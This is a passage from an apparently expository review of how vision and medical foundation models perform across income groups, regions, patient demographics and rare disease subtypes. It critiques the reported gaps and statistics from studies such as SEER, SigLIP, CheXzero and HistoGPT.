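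Differences between the photographs may also contribute. Richards and colleagues describe the image quality of both collections as consistent, and say that the households took and labelled the pictures themselves. *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance* (2024) says instead that DollarStreet's photographers travelled to the regions and focused on disadvantaged and isolated areas. GeoDE's pictures came from local residents, who had to make the object fill at least a quarter of the image, which excludes very small objects. GeoDE probably also covers a narrower range of incomes. Either difference could help explain why its regional gaps are little more than a third of DollarStreet's. The pictures do differ systematically, because a classifier in *GeoDE* (2023), the paper that introduced the collection, could tell which of the two a picture came from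 with 96.1% accuracy.

The conclusion can therefore depend on which test is used. *DataComp* (2023), which introduced the pretraining collection of that name, reported that accuracy on GeoDE rose with scale in every region, with no apparent geographic bias. DINOv2, which was pretrained on curated data, had the smallest GeoDE gap (2.5 points) of the 98 models that Richards and colleagues tested, but its gap on DollarStreet was still substantial.

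### A billion unfiltered photographs

Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*. They pretrained a family of networks called SEER on a billion random public Instagram images, without labels, captions or filtering. A sample of these images came from 192 countries, so the pretraining data included the poorer regions, though some were probably rare.

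Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on 127,000 ImageNet photographs of similar objects before testing them on DollarStreet. The table shows top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. The income gap is high-income accuracy minus low-income accuracy, and the regional gap is accuracy for Europe minus accuracy for Africa.

| Pretraining | Low income (%) | High income (%) | Income gap (points) | Africa (%) | Europe (%) | Regional gap (points) |
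|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with labels | 48.3 | 77.9 | 29.6 | 54.2 | 76.2 | 22.0 |
| SEER, same network design | 59.5 | 86.0 | 26.5 | 66.0 | 84.6 | 18.6 |
| SEER, 10 billion parameters | 59.7 | 86.6 | 26.9 | 65.9 | 85.6 | 19.7 |

Goyal and colleagues emphasise relative improvement. With the same network design, accuracy rose in relative terms by 23% on pictures from low-income households and by 10% on pictures from high-income ones. The relative figure is partly higher for low-income households because their accuracy started lower. In percentage points, accuracy rose by 11.2 for low-income households and 8.1 for high-income ones, which narrowed the gap by about 3 points. But SEER removed a larger share of the errors for high-income households (37%) than for low-income ones (22%).

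Effective robustness gives a way to choose between these descriptions. If we again assume a line with slope 1 through the ImageNet model, a network with SEER's 86.0% on high-income homes would score 60.6% on low-income ones. SEER scored 59.5%. For Africa, the line predicts 66.0%, which is SEER's score. The average and the worst group both improved by about as much as they would with a generally better model, as happened with the worst region in Miller and colleagues' satellite images. Enlarging the SEER network to 10 billion parameters helped high-income homes slightly more than low-income ones.

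### A hundred billion image-text pairs

Wang and colleagues trained SigLIP models of three sizes on an unfiltered web collection of 100 billion pairs and on random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs from it. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, repeating the smaller datasets, so the comparison measures the effect of more varied data rather than longer training.

For the largest model, increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet only from 74.4% to 75.1%. The changes weren't statistically significant across the standard tests, which mostly reflect Western countries, but they were significant on tests of cultural diversity (p = 0.002).

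However, the biggest gains on those tests were in recognising places rather than objects. When the model was given ten labelled examples per class and had to tell where a DollarStreet picture came from, accuracy rose from 40.9% to 46.3%. Zero-shot accuracy in recognising the objects in DollarStreet rose only from 51.4% to 52.6%.

The gap in object recognition between income groups barely changed:

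| Model | Pretraining pairs | Poorest households (%) | Richest households (%) | Income gap (points) | GeoDE regional gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 10 billion | 31.6 | 61.5 | 29.9 | 5.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 100 billion | 32.0 | 61.0 | 29.0 | 4.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 10 billion | 35.7 | 65.5 | 29.8 | 4.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 100 billion | 33.7 | 64.1 | 30.4 | 2.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | 10 billion | 33.9 | 66.9 | 33.0 | 3.0 |
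| ViT-H/14 | 100 billion | 34.1 | 66.1 | 32.1 | 2.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the extra data reduced disparities, and on GeoDE it did at all three model sizes. On DollarStreet, the income gap narrowed by about one percentage point for two models and widened for the third. Where the gap narrowed, accuracy fell more for the richest households than it rose for the poorest. These changes could be noise. The test had about 21,000 pictures in four income bands, so each band's accuracy has a standard error of around 0.7 points even if the bands are equally large.

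The relation between concept frequency and accuracy would predict roughly this, because a larger random sample doesn't change the proportions of open fires and gas cookers.

Changing the proportions of the data had clearer effects, both bad and good. Wang and colleagues used CLIP to select the 5 billion English pairs whose images and texts matched best, and compared them with a random English sample of the same size. The filtered data improved results on standard tests but worsened them on cultural diversity. Because the two samples had the same size and language, the loss must come from the selection. In a separate experiment, they took seven languages that together made up only 0.8% of the data and raised each to 1%. Image-caption matching improved markedly in those languages and worsened only a little in the others. This experiment rebalanced only languages, so it doesn't show whether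 rebalancing would also narrow the income gap in object recognition.

### Patient groups in chest X-rays

In medicine, the broad label is a disease and the subclasses are often groups of patients. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, studied CheXzero, a model that starts from CLIP's weights and trains on chest X-rays paired with their written reports, without disease labels. It diagnoses by zero-shot classification, using prompts such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia".

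On 666 X-rays from Stanford, CheXzero's AUC was between 0.92 and 0.94 for three conditions, as good as or better than three board-certified radiologists. But the gaps between patient groups were larger for the model. The measure was the difference in false-negative rate, the share of patients with a condition whom the model or radiologist misses:

underdiagnosis disparity = FNR(group 1) − FNR(group 2)

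Despite its high average accuracy, the model had larger disparities than the radiologists for all three conditions, especially between Black women and white men. All of these groups appear in MIMIC, the Boston collection that supplied CheXzero's training data. Black patients account for 16% of its images and women for 48%, so rarity can't explain the disadvantage for women.

The paper's statistics overstate how precisely the gaps are known. Some P values are as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which a rank test on 666 images cannot produce. The test was presumably run on 1,000 random resamples of the same images, which aren't independent evidence. In a Spanish collection, the largest gap between women and men was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.5 to 26.0. There were only 102 cases, and if half were women, an ordinary interval would extend at least 15 points in each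 direction.

Part of the disparity may also come from the model's cut-off between healthy and ill. On MIMIC, the groups whose illnesses CheXzero missed more often, such as patients aged 18 to 40, also had fewer false alarms. A single cut-off produces this pattern when one group has lower illness scores overall, even if the model ranks the patients within each group equally well. A different cut-off might therefore help the patients it misses more than better features would.

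Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with a conventional classifier trained on disease labels. The two had almost the same AUC on MIMIC (0.85 for CheXzero and 0.84 for the conventional classifier). CheXzero had smaller gaps on MIMIC's test images, but the conventional classifier generally had smaller gaps on the four collections from other hospitals. Caption-based pretraining therefore did not consistently reduce the gaps when average accuracy was about equal.

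Image quality varied across these collections, and Yang and colleagues couldn't tell how much this affected their results. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) examined such factors directly in a classifier for enlarged hearts. The classifier detected 59% of cases in X-rays taken from back to front, but 46% in those taken from front to back, a view that magnifies the heart's outline. Bissoto and colleagues then looked for hidden stratification by clustering the images. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across 15 clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on patient and image records. The clusters were more strongly related to the X-ray view and to devices such as tubes than to demographics.

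Some of the wider range is due to the method, which used the classifier's own predictions as an input to the clustering. The worst cluster consisted almost entirely of images that the classifier had labelled positive. The same study also shows that a racial gap can go in the opposite direction. The classifier detected 60% of enlarged hearts in Black patients, compared with 47% in all patients, though it also gave Black patients more false alarms.

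Researchers can rule out image quality as the cause of an accuracy gap by changing only the description of the patient. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 radiology cases, presenting each case with eight combinations of race and sex. Basic prompts led to ten significant differences in accuracy between groups, while prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning led to none, although average accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of prompt. These counts don't measure the size of the gaps, but the results show that a stated race or sex can affect a diagnosis when the case is otherwise the same.

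### Disease subtypes

Subtypes of a disease are closer to the subclasses in BREEDS. *Generating dermatopathology reports from gigapixel whole slide images with HistoGPT* (2025) includes a test on basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The training labels named the cancer but not its subtypes, which appeared only in the text of the pathologists' reports. The training data therefore still included the subtypes, just as CLIP's training data might include polar bears only in captioned pictures.

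On slides from another group of patients, HistoGPT told three subtypes apart with a weighted F1 score of 0.63 (F1 combines precision with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect). Two CLIP-style models scored 0.54 and 0.50. They were especially weak on the infiltrating subtype, which grows more aggressively and relapses more often. Models can evidently learn about unlabelled subtypes from report text, but less reliably for the subtype that matters most. The test required naming the subtype, so it doesn't show how often the models would recognise each subtype as cancer.

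*CanID* (2025) covers subtypes that were missing from training. CanID is a conventional classifier, not a foundation model, and it identifies childhood cancers from gene activity instead of images. Its developers tested it on 202 samples from 97 rare subtypes. It left 52% of the samples unclassified, compared with 3% in an ordinary test set. When it did classify a sample, it often chose the parent type, such as neuroblastoma for a ganglioneuroblastoma. Many patients would get no diagnosis, but CanID's scores were a far better warning of an unseen subclass than the confidence of Su and colleagues' ResNet-50 was on Living-17.

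Pretraining seems to help when a rare subtype has a few labelled examples. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) trained classifiers to diagnose sarcomas and tumours that resemble them, using one to eight slides per diagnosis. Every pathology foundation model tested did better than a ResNet-50. All the models did better when the training and test slides came from the same scanner, so a gap between hospitals may reflect their equipment rather than the disease.

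These results are for average accuracy, so they don't show whether the gap between rare and common tumours closed. *The role of artificial intelligence-based foundation models and “copilots” in cancer pathology*, a 2025 review, likewise reports a single AUC of 0.95 across nine common and seven rare cancers for Virchow, a foundation model pretrained on 1.5 million slides. The AUC for the rare cancers alone could be lower.

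More pretraining data isn't clearly the remedy for pathology models either. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (2025) found correlations of 0.29 to 0.74 between a model's performance and the size or diversity of its pretraining data, but most were not statistically significant. The significant ones were between performance on tasks about tissue form and the number of patients (0.73) and variety of tissue sites (0.74). Larger collections often have more patients and more tissue sites, so these correlations can't separate the effect of variety from that of size.
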